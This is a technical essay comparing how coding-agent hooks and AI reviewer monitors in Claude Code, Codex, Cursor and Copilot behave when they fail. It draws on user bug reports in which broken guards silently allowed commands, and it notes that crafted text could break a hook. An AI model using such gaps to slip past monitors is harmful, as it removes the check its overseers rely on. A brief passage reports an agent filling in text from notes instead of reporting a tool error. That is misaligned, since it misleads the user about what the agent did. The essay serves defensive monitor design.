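Copilot has the most sensible rule for "ask". Its command-line version prompts the user if it can. In the cloud, or in the command-line version's autopilot mode, Copilot denies the call. This can interrupt useful work, but an "ask" answer doesn't permit the call to run without a person's agreement.

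In these cases, the reply passes schema validation, so a test that checks only whether Cursor accepts it will pass, and the hook's author may wrongly conclude that the hook works. It is safer to return "ask" for a harmless command and check whether an approval prompt appears. cdot65's *Design Decisions* records that the developer of one Cursor add-on learned by testing the effect that `"permission": "deny"` doesn't block a user's prompt from being sent. That type of hook has to return `"continue": false` instead.

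### Hooks that never run

Settings such as `onFailure` take effect only after the runtime tries to call a hook. A configuration mistake can prevent the runtime from trying, leaving no failed run to trigger a block.

If one entry in a dedicated hooks file is malformed, Copilot drops that entry, logs the error and loads the others. If the hooks are part of a general settings file, Copilot rejects all the hooks in that file when one entry is malformed. In both cases, the command-line version prints a warning for repository hooks and the agent starts anyway.

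Dropping only the invalid entry is usually better than rejecting all the hooks, because a typo in a formatter's entry then leaves a security hook in place. This doesn't help if the typo is in the security hook's own entry. Rejecting all the hooks is strict parsing, but if the agent starts anyway, it removes more protection than tolerant parsing would. Users still need a way to mark a security hook as required, so that the agent won't start without it.

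Other mistakes leave a valid entry that never matches anything. In Claude Code, a hook for every tool on an MCP server called `memory` needs the pattern `mcp__memory__.*`. The pattern `mcp__memory` matches only a tool with exactly that name, and no such tool exists, so the hook never runs. A hook that matches only the Bash tool also never runs on a Windows computer without Git Bash, because Claude Code uses its PowerShell tool there.

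Time limits cause trouble when people copy them between agents, because Claude Code, Codex and Copilot measure them in seconds and Gemini CLI uses milliseconds. A limit of 30 gives a script 30 seconds in Claude Code but 0.03 seconds in Gemini CLI, which is too short for most scripts to finish. A five-second limit written as 5000 for Gemini CLI would, if copied to Claude Code, let a stalled script hold up the agent for 83 minutes.

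Codex runs a hook that a user or project supplied only after the user has reviewed and trusted its exact definition. If the definition changes, Codex skips the hook until the user has reviewed it again, and prints a warning at startup. This protects people from malicious hooks in code they download, but if a developer corrects the command that starts a guard, the guard stays off until someone approves the correction. Codex also skips hooks that consult a model or run in the background, because it doesn't support either kind yet.

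Even a correctly configured hook may not be run for every action. OpenAI described its pre-tool hooks as a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary because they covered only some of the ways Codex could act. A failure setting has no effect on a call that the runtime never submits to the monitor. Anderson's second requirement in 1972 was that the monitor must always be invoked.

### Guardrail or gate

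The best argument for failing open is that a runtime can't determine a hook's purpose. Anthropic's guide to hooks lists formatting files, sending notifications and blocking commands as uses of the same mechanism. Cursor also lists analytics and scanning for leaked secrets. Stopping the agent because a notification script broke would waste the user's time without improving safety.

Logging scripts are a better example than formatters, which normally run after an edit, when a failure can no longer block it. Cursor's sample configuration runs an audit script before every shell command, alongside a script called `block-git.sh`. If both failed closed, a full disk that kept the audit script from writing its log could also block every shell command. Some companies would want that because they must keep a record of everything an agent does, but most individual developers probably wouldn't.

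cdot65 defends failing open even for a security tool. The add-on sends Cursor's prompts and responses to a scanning service called Prisma AIRS, which looks for problems such as malicious code and attempts to manipulate the model. If the service is unreachable, the configuration file is missing or the add-on's own code crashes, the text goes through. The stated reason is that infrastructure problems shouldn't stop a developer's work: "Security scanning is a guardrail, not a gate."

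Failing open is reasonable for this add-on. It scans every prompt and response, so if it failed closed, an outage would stop all work with the agent. Each scan already takes about 0.6 seconds when the service is healthy. Missing one scan of a prompt also seldom causes irreversible harm by itself. The case for failing open is much weaker when a hook is the only check before an agent deletes a database.

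The add-on catches its own errors and then lets the text through, so Cursor receives an ordinary reply from a hook that seems healthy. Turning on `failClosed`, Cursor's setting for hook failures, would make no difference in those cases.

Augment Code, another vendor of coding agents, also has its agent run the tool if a hook crashes or times out, but it tells developers to keep security hooks fast and have them exit with code 2 when they can't reach a decision. This approach lets a formatting hook fail open and a security hook fail closed under the same runtime. It also handles errors that only the script can detect, such as a missing helper program or a request it can't read.

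However, a script can't exit with 2 if it never starts or if the runtime stops it for taking too long. Only the runtime can block the call in those cases. An author who follows Augment Code's advice in Claude Code therefore still needs `onFailure`, and one who uses Copilot has no documented way to make a timeout block the call.

Saltzer and Schroeder's point that people notice wrongful refusals sooner than wrongful permissions also applies to hooks. A user whose broken logging script blocks every command can soon set it to let commands run when it fails. When a guard hook breaks, Claude Code usually shows an error notice, but it may go unread during an unattended run.

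The counterargument is that users annoyed by broken hooks may remove more protection than they need to. Claude Code can't disable a single hook while keeping it in the configuration. Its temporary switch turns off all of a user's hooks, including the guards, except those an administrator manages. If logging scripts failed closed and broke often, some users would probably use that switch.

Blocking the call when a hook fails seems the better default for hooks that run before a tool call. An author who wants a logging script to fail open can usually make it catch its own errors and exit with 0. But a guard script that never starts can't block the call, so in a fail-open runtime its author depends on a fail-closed setting they may not know exists.

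## Systems that refuse to act without a usable verdict

Anthropic and OpenAI usually let a tool call continue when a hook fails, but each also offers a reviewer model that approves actions in the user's place and is designed to fail closed.

### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex runs commands in a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and its access to the network. Codex needs approval to go beyond those limits, for example to edit a file in another folder. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a setting that sends these requests to a second Codex agent instead of the user. This reviewer receives a shortened transcript and the exact action requested. It can look up missing context but can't change anything. Actions that stay inside the sandbox run without review.

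The reviewer first appeared in March 2026 under the name "guardian". The code change that introduced it, *Add guardian approval MVP*, asks it for a JSON answer with four fields, like this:

```json
{
  "risk_level": "high",
  "risk_score": 90,
  "rationale": "This would send a private key to an unknown server",
  "evidence": [
    { "message": "The user asked for a test run", "why": "Nobody approved an upload" }
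  ]
}
```

Codex approved an action if the reviewer scored it below 80. The reviewer had 90 seconds to answer. If it couldn't start, ran out of time or gave a malformed answer, Codex set the score to 100 itself, so the usual comparison always led to a denial.

Returning "denied" when a review fails is a neat way to fail closed, because failures don't need a separate branch in which a programmer might forget to block the action. But it presents a network fault as a judgment about risk. The review function returned "denied" for both a timeout and a dangerous command, so the calling code couldn't tell them apart. Only the accompanying warning gave the real cause.

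The format also recorded risk as both a label and a score, but the final comparison used only the score. If the reviewer labeled an action high-risk but scored it 70, Codex would have approved it unless an earlier check caught the contradiction.

OpenAI's reviewer used GPT-5.4 where the provider offered it and otherwise fell back to the model already running the session. Requiring GPT-5.4 would have made every review fail on providers without it, and the fail-closed rule would then have blocked every action under review.

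*guardian initial feedback / tweaks* (Cunningham, 2026) stopped Codex from passing the agent's own justification to the reviewer as the reason for a retry. By April the reviewer's answer had fields for risk, authorization, outcome and rationale, according to *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026). OpenAI (2026) explained in May that the reviewer can approve even a high-risk action if the user has authorized it clearly enough, which a single risk score can't express well.

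Codex probably still denies requests when a review fails. Vaughan's *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (2026) reports that in April it still did so after API errors, timeouts and malformed reasoning data. OpenAI has fixed the earlier confusion between timeouts and denials by separating them, and Codex now tells the main agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe. But OpenAI's documentation doesn't cover malformed answers or a reviewer that can't start, so the March code remains the clearest evidence for those cases.

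After a reasoned denial, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same result through a workaround. It interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. The user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the retry goes back to the reviewer, which may deny it again, so this override is unlikely to help while the reviewer is down.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them, and the other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After those denials, Codex found a safer way to continue four times and stopped to ask the user three times. If the snapshot counts failed reviews as denials, at most seven of the 720 reviews failed, or about 1%. The paper doesn't separate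 failures from reasoned denials, so the true number could be zero.

In their synthetic tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted and 99.3% of actions caused by malicious instructions in the material the agent read. Failing closed does not stop the rest, because the reviewer returned valid approvals for them.

### Claude Code's auto mode

In Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewer is a model that Anthropic calls the classifier. New sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans start in this mode by default from August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* gives the order of checks. The user's own rules come first. Most reads, and most edits in the working directory, then run without review. The classifier judges most of the remaining actions, including shell commands.

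Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's two stages. The first outputs a single token, "yes" to block or "no" to allow, which leaves little room for malformed output. It errs toward blocking, and in a test on 10,000 real calls it wrongly flagged 8.5% of them. The second stage reasons in writing about only the flagged actions, and it reduced that rate to 0.4%.

When the classifier gives no verdict, the outcome depends on why. The table follows Anthropic's published error guide as of late November 2026.

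| Why there is no verdict | What happens to the action | Does retrying help? |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The classifier model is overloaded, unreachable or too slow | It doesn't run | Usually, after a few seconds |
| The classifier's answer doesn't parse | It doesn't run | Usually |
| A separate safety check refuses the classifier's request because of something earlier in the conversation | It doesn't run | No, because the same content would trigger the check again |
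| The conversation is too long for the classifier | A person decides in an interactive session; otherwise it doesn't run | Only once the conversation is shorter |

Claude Code reports a denial differently depending on whether the classifier returned a usable verdict. When the classifier judges an action dangerous, the user gets a notification and can retry the action with manual approval from a list of recent denials. If the classifier's answer didn't parse, or a safety check refused the classifier's request, the user gets no notification and the action isn't added to the list. An interactive session still shows a dim line under the call to indicate that it didn't run.

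When a safety check refuses the classifier's request, Claude Code tells the model that the refusal isn't a judgment about the action and that the model should move on to other tasks. Before version 2.1.225, Claude Code gave the model the same message for these refusals as for a real block. A model that confuses the two may abandon a good approach because of an outage, or keep trying a dangerous command after a real block.

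Oddly, the reasoned denial may now explain less. In most sessions since version 2.1.208, the model sees only the words "Blocked by classifier".

Claude Code runs a `PermissionDenied` hook after every denial in auto mode, and the hook can signal that the model may retry. Anthropic notes that Claude Code ignores this signal when there was no verdict, so the model's next step depends on Claude Code's own error message.

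If the classifier stays down, an agent can keep retrying and being refused forever. In some sessions, which use a newer arrangement, Anthropic's server supplies the verdict, and Claude Code tells the model whether one retry can help and sometimes makes it wait before retrying. Since version 2.1.280, Claude Code also stops the turn in these sessions after ten responses in a row without a verdict.

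Anthropic has also made some failures less disruptive without letting any unchecked action through. Under the May 2026 rules in Anthropic's *Error reference*, an unattended run ended when the conversation became too long for the classifier. By November, Claude Code refused the action and kept the run going, much as the newer BGP rules withdraw one route instead of resetting the session. An expired login used to make auto mode deny every action it checked until the login was renewed. Claude Code now renews the login and repeats the request once.

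Handing the decision to a person can let dangerous actions through. In a study for Anthropic, a research vendor replaced one permission prompt in each tester's session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the 1,053 testers refused it, whereas auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and they refused more often early in a session, about 17% of the time. A developer who rarely sees a prompt and could lose their own files may refuse more often, but the study gives little reason to treat a human fallback as equivalent to blocking.

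Claude Code also rejects some verdicts that arrive intact. If a hook changes a call's input after the server has reviewed it, the approval no longer covers what would run, so Claude Code denies the call. The model can then reissue the call for a new review. Envoy's gateway had no such safeguard when it rewrote tool calls that another program had already approved.

### Checks in custom agents

Developers who build their own agents with OpenAI's tools don't get Auto-review by default. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* tells them to add their own checks and, for cybersecurity work, to fail closed if a review times out or becomes unavailable.

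OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, can also pause. When a tool needs approval, the SDK records the request instead of running the tool, and returns the run's state so the application can store it and resume later. If nobody answers, the request stays pending and the tool doesn't run. This works well for actions that can wait, such as a refund, but poorly for an agent partway through repairing a server.

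The same guide contains an example that can fail open. A small agent checks whether a customer is asking for help with math homework, and this line determines whether to stop the request:

```js
tripwireTriggered: result.finalOutput?.isMathHomework === true
```

If the checking agent finishes without an output, the expression before `===` has no value, so it doesn't equal `true` and the main agent runs. This matters little for a homework check, but a developer might copy the line to protect a database. Replacing `=== true` with `!== false` would let the request continue only if the check explicitly returned `false`. This change applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

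Claude Code blocks a tool call when a callback (a hook function registered through Anthropic's Agent SDK) times out. If the callback instead returns an empty object, `{}`, that counts as no decision, and the normal permission rules apply. Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks* lists logging as a use for callbacks, in addition to security checks, so a slow logging function can block a harmless call.

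An unofficial Rust SDK, documented on docs.rs, does the opposite. When a hook callback exceeds its time limit, 30 seconds by default, the SDK logs a warning and allows the call. The stated purpose is to keep a misbehaving hook from permanently blocking a session. But denying the call at the time limit would also end the wait. The session would lose only the calls that the broken hook covers, though that could be all of them.

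Research designs that check tool calls before they run give less guidance on handling failures. Neither the formal model of Solko-Breslin and colleagues nor the one in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* includes an outcome for a check that crashes. No monitor failed in the runs of *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, so the experiment can't show how its agent would respond to a failure. The vocabulary check in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* handles malformed messages but doesn't cover failure of the checking program itself.

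### Why reviewers fail closed and hooks fail open

The most likely explanation is that each system's default after a monitor failure roughly matches what would have happened if nobody had added the monitor. If a user removes a hook, calls go through the normal permission rules. If a user turns off the reviewer, an action that needed its approval doesn't run until a person agrees to it.

Both companies describe the reviewer as a replacement for a person. OpenAI calls Auto-review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", and Anthropic calls its classifier a substitute for a human approver. Neither company says this is why it treats reviewers and hooks differently, so that explanation is an inference. Anthropic's callbacks also fit it badly, since they are optional additions and still block on a timeout. Vaughan, an outside commentator, justifies Codex's rule by saying that an ambiguous result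 at a security-critical gate must lead to denial, but doesn't mention hooks.

The amount of work an outage would block may be part of the reason too. Only 7.2% of the actions in OpenAI's snapshot went to the reviewer, so an outage would not have blocked the rest. Claude Code can likewise keep reading files and editing the working directory while its classifier is down. A hook, by contrast, may cover every tool call, so if it failed closed, one broken script could stop the agent completely. The 7.2% figure understates the effect of an outage, however, because a task often can't finish without the one step that needs approval, such as downloading a software package.

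Whether a check replaces human approval or is an optional addition to it also depends on how people use the agent. If a company turns off permission prompts and relies on a hook to catch dangerous commands, the hook replaces the human approver. The runtime still treats the hook as optional and, by default, lets the call continue when the hook breaks.

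## What users have reported: lost denials and locked agents

One Cursor user had a hook meant only to stop the agent from running `git push`, which uploads a developer's saved changes to a shared server. The hook detected the command and returned "deny", but Cursor ran the push anyway.

### A denial broken by the command it refused

The user described the problem on Cursor's support forum, in the thread *beforeShellExecution hook*. The hook's script printed its verdict from a JSON template and inserted the text of the blocked command to tell the agent what the hook had refused.

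This worked for a plain `git push`. But in JSON, a quotation mark inside a text value needs a backslash before it, and the script didn't add any. An invented hook with the same fault, blocking a command that only prints a word, would send this:

```text
{ "permission": "deny", "agent_message": "Blocked: echo "hello"" }
```

The parser takes the message to end just before `hello`, finds a word where it expects a comma or a closing brace, and stops with an error. With the backslashes, the reply is valid:

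```json
{ "permission": "deny", "agent_message": "Blocked: echo \"hello\"" }
```

The user's command committed changes with a message and then pushed them. Quotation marks and line breaks in the command corrupted the reply denying it, so Cursor 2.5.17 discarded the denial and ran the command without a warning. The user thought Cursor should have blocked the command, or at least asked first.

The user had already found that building the reply with a JSON tool, which adds the backslashes automatically, fixes the problem. A Cursor staff member agreed that this was the best workaround, called failing open "the wrong default" for security hooks, and passed the report on. The thread ends there, and Cursor's documentation still listed failing open as the default in September 2026.

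The field that broke the reply was irrelevant to the decision. If the script had printed "deny" and a fixed message, Cursor would have blocked the push. In Poll's terms, this is a forwarding flaw, because the script passed on a string it should have treated as untrusted data.

### Failures that follow the content

A hook's overall failure rate can badly understate the share of dangerous commands that get past it, because the failures may fall mostly on denials. In the `git push` case, the script's "allow" reply was fixed text that no command could break, and only the denials contained pasted text that could break them. A hook like this could fail on one call in a thousand and still let through far more than one dangerous command in a thousand.

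Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 commands and such a hook decides to deny 20 of them, half of which contain a quotation mark or a line break. The hook then garbles ten replies:

$$P(\text{garbled}) = \frac{10}{10{,}000} = 0.1\%, \qquad P(\text{garbled} \mid \text{deny}) = \frac{10}{20} = 50\%$$

A vendor who tracked only the first number would see a hook that works 99.9% of the time, even though it loses half its denials.

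In this example, every garbled reply was meant as a refusal, so a runtime that blocked on garbled replies would block correctly all ten times. If the script also pasted the command into its "allow" reply, failing closed would also block harmless commands that contain quotation marks.

The model that writes the command may be working from a file or web page that someone else wrote. The characters that break a hook can therefore get into the command by accident, as apparently happened here, or because someone planted them. A failure rate measured in ordinary use is weak evidence of the rate when an attacker can influence the text.

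Long input can cause a hook to fail, as punctuation can. In *preToolUse hook fails with ENAMETOOLONG for large files*, _lonelywaitingliu reported a Cursor hook on Windows that failed when the content it had to check was too long. Another user had the same problem, and staff filed a bug. If Cursor's usual default applies to this failure, the largest edits go through unchecked.

*Item 34*, a chapter in an online guide to Claude Code, goes further and states that hook failures correlate with the unusual cases the hook was meant to handle. This is not always true, because a mistyped file path breaks a hook for every command. But it is a fair warning about testing, because an author will probably try a new guard on the simplest command it should refuse, and the `git push` hook passed that test.

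### One invisible character

A byte-order mark is an invisible character that some programs put at the start of text to indicate its encoding. A user of Cursor 3.13.10 found one at the start of the requests that Cursor sent to hooks (*On Windows, Cursor’s hook stdin JSON payload includes a UTF-8 BOM*). JavaScript's standard JSON parser rejects text that begins this way, so the hook couldn't read the request it was supposed to judge.

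Many scripts catch such an error to avoid crashing. If the script then returns an empty object, which means "no objection", the guard lets every command through and nobody sees an error. Logging the raw input showed that the hook ran every time, though the user had first suspected that subagents, the helpers an agent starts for parts of a task, were bypassing it.

Cursor's staff confirmed the bug and traced it to the way PowerShell passes text to another program. They noted that the example in Cursor's documentation had the same problem, and gave no date for a fix. Until the bug is fixed, a hook can remove the byte-order mark before parsing. This is harmless and doesn't require guessing what the sender meant, because the internet standard for JSON permits parsers to ignore the mark.

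Staff also recommended Cursor's `failClosed` setting for guard hooks, but it can't help if the script catches the error and prints a valid reply.

In August 2026, a user reported in a thread titled *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails* that Cursor's agent had read a folder that hooks were supposed to keep it out of. The folder belonged to Claude Code, and three of the hooks had `failClosed` turned on. When the user ran the hook script by hand on a sample request, it returned "deny".

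The user reasonably but wrongly concluded that Cursor had never started the script, since `failClosed` would have blocked the agent if Cursor had tried and failed. A staff member replied that the hooks had run, but the byte-order mark had broken their parsing and the script's own error handler had returned "allow". The manual test had passed because the sample request had no mark.

After the user removed the mark in the script, the guard soon blocked the agent, and the user's other guardrails began working too. So the thread isn't evidence that Cursor skipped the hooks, although its title and first post suggest it. The thread shows that `failClosed` works only if the runtime starts the hook and then receives the hook's failure. In this case, the failure didn't reach the runtime.

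### Hooks that never ran, or seemed not to

*Cursor CLI ignores hooks from marketplace plugin* describes a case where the first condition wasn't met. A June 2026 version of Cursor's command-line program loaded an installed plugin's rules and skills but didn't run its hooks. The same hooks worked in the editor, so a developer who had tested them there had no reason to expect them to fail in the terminal. Staff confirmed the bug and advised defining the hooks in a separate file.

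Cursor seems to have fixed this by August. In *Cursor-agent CLI never invokes hooks.json on Linux (2026.08.11)*, a Linux user quoted the release notes for version 2026.08.11, which list plugin hooks as now running.

That user complained that no hooks ran on Linux, although the same configuration worked on a Mac. As a test, the user had each hook start by writing to a log file, but the file never appeared. Staff investigated and said the hooks did start. Some failed with exit code 127, which means the shell couldn't find a command, and others exited with 0 without the output Cursor expected. The command-line program displayed none of this.

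Staff suggested that the log file might be elsewhere because the user was working inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files. In their latest reply, they asked for the session log, so nobody has confirmed this explanation yet.

*Hooks intermittently non-functional on Windows* describes a similar problem. The hooks ran and exited with code 0, but all returned nothing. The user traced this to Cursor's request, which gave the project's path in a Unix format that Windows can't use.

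In all of these cases, the user saw an installed guard that did nothing, but the causes were in different programs. Running the script by hand is a poor way to tell the causes apart, as the byte-order mark case showed, because it leaves out everything Cursor does before and after the script runs.

### Eleven hooks and one space

Mercer's *Claude Code Hook Exit 127?* summarizes a Claude Code bug report, issue 81458, in which eleven hooks reportedly missed 6,865 invocations in one session, the largest number in any of these reports. The path to a project's folder contained a space and wasn't quoted in the configuration. The shell took the part before the space for the whole command and couldn't find it. Each attempt ended with exit code 127, so the calls went ahead.

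This is a second-hand account. Mercer is a pen name of the developer-tools team at Aident, a company that sells integrations for agents.

Even if the number is exact, it is a count of missed checks, not dangerous actions. If each hook ran at most once per tool call, the session included at least 625 calls. Working hooks might have refused many of those calls or none.

These eleven hooks shared a folder, so a fault in that folder affected all of them. If each had failed independently one time in a hundred, the probability of all eleven failing on the same call would have been $10^{-22}$. A developer who installs a second guard as a backup gains little if the runtime starts it in the same way from the same place.

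The fix is to have Claude Code start the program directly, with the path as a single item, so that no shell can split it. Mercer also suggests starting each guard through a small wrapper that exits with 2, the code for "block", when the guard or a program it needs is missing. If the wrapper can't start, Claude Code's `onFailure` setting, which Anthropic added on 8 October 2026, can still block the call. suwa_nobu reports in *Claude Code の守りのフックは、台本が壊れると黙って通す。2.1.295 の onFailure で止まった* that with this setting, a broken guard stopped the call instead of letting it through.

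Mercer warns that a hook in this state can still appear in Claude Code's list of configured hooks. Mercer advises testing it through the agent with two harmless actions, one that the guard should allow and one that it should refuse.

A verdict can also disappear when every hook works. In *On Claude Code 2.1.319, one hook's defer erased another hook's ask*, rulestack reports a case from November 2026 in which two hooks returned valid replies on time for the same shell command in an interactive session. One returned "ask" and the other "defer", which Claude Code doesn't act on in such sessions. Claude Code mistakenly let the "defer" replace the "ask", so the command ran without a prompt. Version 2.1.322 shows the prompt.

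### Agents locked by their own guards

Other users had the opposite problem. In May 2026, a user found that Cursor 3.4.17 blocked an action whenever a hook returned `null`, the JSON value for "nothing". Earlier versions had let the action proceed. In the thread *Hooks no longer accept null and failed closed*, the user rated Cursor unusable in that state. Staff confirmed the bug, said `null` should count as empty output, and advised returning an empty object until a fix arrived.

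Refusing to treat `null` as permission is defensible by itself, since `null` isn't an approval. The harm came from an update that made this change without warning and broke existing hooks that relied on the old behavior.

The two Cursor cases are also hard to reconcile. Version 2.5.17 ran a command after a reply it couldn't parse, while version 3.4.17 blocked a command after a valid JSON reply. Neither user mentions setting `failClosed`.

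In *Agent Shell hard-locks*, a thread from July 2026, the user had the fail-closed setting on for a guard on shell commands. An internal error sometimes prevented Cursor from starting the guard. Cursor then blocked the command, as the setting requires, and kept blocking shell commands until the user reloaded the window or the fault cleared by itself some minutes later. One log contained the error 163 times. The agent could still edit files and call MCP tools because the fail-closed guard covered only the shell.

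The script wasn't at fault. It finished in about a second outside these bursts of failures, and other hooks failed during them too, including one from another company's plugin. Staff found two causes. Cursor could call a hook a fraction of a second before the component that starts programs was ready, and it could lose track of that component after the user moved an agent into an empty window.

According to the latest reply, Cursor has fixed both problems, and an internal failure to start a hook still counts as a denial under `failClosed`. The user, who left the setting on throughout because "the guard is the point", had asked for Cursor to retry or report a recoverable error, and staff had agreed. That is reasonable as long as the command waits in the meantime, since running it unchecked would defeat the purpose of the setting.

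An agent can be locked out even without a fail-closed setting. When a Windows user has no Cursor hooks, Cursor's command-line program uses the ones written for Claude Code. It wraps each hook in PowerShell commands, but in some environments it then runs the result with Bash. Bash can't read PowerShell, so it stops with a syntax error and exits with code 2, which Cursor treats as an instruction to block. In the thread *Cursor-agent (Windows): imported Claude Code hooks are composed as PowerShell*, a user asked the agent to create a small file. Cursor refused the agent's tool calls, but the run ended with a report of success.

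The user took two days to find the cause. In a follow-up, they compared three runs on the same machine. The file appeared in a clean environment and still appeared after they made Git Bash's programs available, but not once they set `MSYSTEM`, a variable that Git Bash passes to every program it starts. So the same agent could work when started from one terminal window and fail when started from another.

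Staff reproduced the fault. On 19 August a second user confirmed it with a different hook and found that it also blocked read-only planning. In that session the agent couldn't list a folder, so it filled in text from the project's notes, although the user had explicitly asked it to report tool errors. It admitted the substitution. Staff have given no date for a fix. Their workaround is to run the program with a home folder that contains no Claude Code settings.

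Cursor's refusal message made the fault harder to find because it included an instruction not to suggest workarounds. That instruction makes sense after a real denial, but when a hook is broken, it discourages the agent from helping the user repair the hook. The first user suggested reporting a hook that can't run as an error rather than a rejection, much as Codex now separates timeouts from denials.

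The same exit-code conflict occurs in Claude Code. *7 Common Hook Mistakes*, a page from a toolkit for Claude Code hooks, warns that a syntax error in a Bash script also produces exit code 2. If the script covers every tool, the agent can't even read the file that contains the error. The page recommends checking a script's syntax before installing it and limiting a new hook to shell commands.

The page also suggests exiting with 0 when the request contains no command. This would make the guard fail open, because the command also comes out empty when the helper program jq is missing.

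### What these reports can establish

Saltzer and Schroeder expected people to notice a wrongful refusal soon, and users who were watching their agents did. But nobody was watching the refusals in the unattended run that reported success, and the first visible symptom was that a later step found no changes to save. In unattended work, a lockout can go unnoticed about as easily as a lost denial.

Bug reports can't show whether lost denials or locked agents are more common. People write them when they notice a problem and care enough to describe it, and a user whose guard quietly approves everything may never notice. Most threads also describe one person's machine. Nobody knows how many hooks ran without trouble over the same period, so the reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Mercer relays a Reddit post about a plugin that lost roughly 45% of its activations, but that figure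 covers only one plugin.

Counting threads by vendor would also be misleading. Most of these threads concern Cursor, whose failures are easier to document because its staff answer users on a public forum and sometimes confirm faults there. The number of threads isn't evidence that Cursor's hooks are less reliable than other vendors'. Some threads also share a cause, as the two about the byte-order mark do.

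The users' first explanations were often wrong. One user blamed subagents, and another was sure that Cursor had never started the hook. A report therefore deserves more weight once someone else has reproduced the fault or a fix has worked. By that standard, the PowerShell lockout and the byte-order mark problem are well established, but the count of 6,865 missed invocations is not.

The `git push` hook is only one case, but it is enough to show that a failure can depend on the command under review, whatever the overall failure rate. To find out how often this happens, a vendor would have to record both each hook's intended verdict and the verdict the runtime received, and compare them separately for denials and approvals.

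## Certificate revocation and cluster admission: earlier choices between failing open and failing closed

For years, web browsers asked a server whether a website's certificate had been revoked, and accepted the certificate if no answer came. An attacker who could impersonate the website could usually also block the answer. This well-known flaw resembles that of a hook that breaks mainly on the commands it should refuse. The developers of Kubernetes, a system for running software across a group of machines, later faced the same choice with a similar check. They first let requests through by default when the check got no answer, then changed the default to reject them.

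### Checking for a stolen key

If someone steals the cryptographic key behind a website's certificate, they can impersonate the site until the certificate expires, unless the issuing authority revokes it and browsers learn of the revocation. In *Revocation doesn't work* (ImperialViolet blog, 2011), Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, described two ways browsers can learn this. The authority can publish a certificate revocation list (CRL), which contains the serial numbers of revoked certificates. It can also run an Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) server, which answers a query about one certificate with a signed, dated statement that typically stays valid for a few days.

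If the OCSP server doesn't answer, the browser can reject the certificate (hard-fail, or failing closed) or accept it (soft-fail, or failing open). Netcraft's *Certificate revocation*, written after the Heartbleed flaw, reports that every browser soft-failed by default.

Langley's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (ImperialViolet, 2014) argues against hard-fail, in which a browser rejects a certificate if it can't reach the OCSP server to check whether the certificate has been revoked. Those connections sometimes fail without an attack. Hotel Wi-Fi, for example, often has a login page that uses a certificate but blocks all other traffic, including to the OCSP server, so under hard-fail a guest couldn't log in. And if every browser hard-failed, anyone who overloaded one certificate authority's OCSP server could take down many websites. Langley doubted that the authorities could afford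 to defend their servers against that.

But soft-fail has a serious weakness, because an attacker who blocks the revocation check can get a revoked certificate accepted. In ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), Langley compared soft-fail to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". An attacker has to intercept the victim's traffic to use a revoked certificate at all. Someone who runs a fake Wi-Fi hotspot, or a government that controls the cables into a country, intercepts all of that traffic and can block the revocation check too.

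How much a soft-fail check is worth depends on how many attackers can do this. Let $s$ be the share of checks that succeed when nobody interferes, and $b$ the share of attackers who can block the check. The share of attacks it stops is at most

$$s(1-b)$$

The 99% in Langley's seat belt analogy is a figure of speech, not a measurement. If the check works 99% of the time when nobody blocks it ($s = 0.99$), it stops about half of all attacks when half of the attackers can block it, and none when all of them can.

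GRC's *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?* defends soft-fail by arguing that many attackers can't block the check. Langley had already considered attackers who control traffic near the website but not near the visitor. They can present a signed statement, issued before the revocation, that the certificate is valid, and this works until the statement expires. They can also use their control of the site to obtain new certificates. For browsers, Langley has the better argument. GRC's point is stronger for signed programs, for which Langley makes an exception. An attacker can email someone a malicious program without controlling that person's network, so even a soft-fail check makes the attack considerably harder.

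### What replaced the live check

The live checks were also slow: a successful one took about 300 milliseconds at the median and nearly a second on average. Each check also revealed to the certificate authority which site a person was visiting. In 2012 Chrome's developers therefore planned to stop making most of these checks and instead send every copy of Chrome a list of revoked certificates through the browser's update mechanism.

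An attacker can also block updates to Chrome's revocation list, but has to block every update from the time the authority revokes the certificate, whereas a live check only has to be blocked during the attack. The list's limited size is a disadvantage, because it covers only some high-value revocations and couldn't have held the large number that followed Heartbleed. Langley had hoped authorities would separate security-related revocations from administrative ones so that Chrome could leave out the administrative ones, but mostly they didn't.

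In another replacement, OCSP stapling, the website's server fetches the signed statement in advance and sends it with the certificate, so the browser doesn't have to contact anyone else. Stapling alone doesn't solve the problem, because a browser that soft-fails will also accept a certificate with no statement attached. An extension called Must Staple marks a certificate as one that browsers should reject if no statement is attached. This amounts to hard-fail, but a website can fetch its next statement well before the old one expires, so a short outage at the authority does no harm.

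According to *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*, a very small percentage of subscribers to Let's Encrypt, a large nonprofit certificate authority, requested Must Staple, and Let's Encrypt stopped accepting those requests in May 2025.

Short-lived certificates apply the same idea without a separate statement. If a certificate lasts only days, an authority can decline to renew it, and browsers will refuse it once it expires. Browsers already fail closed on expired certificates, and few people object because site owners have had time to renew. Let's Encrypt has moved in this direction, but de Wet reports a lifetime of 45 days in *45-day certificates from May, says Let's Encrypt after dismantling OCSP*, so a thief could still use a stolen key for several weeks unless a revocation list blocks it.

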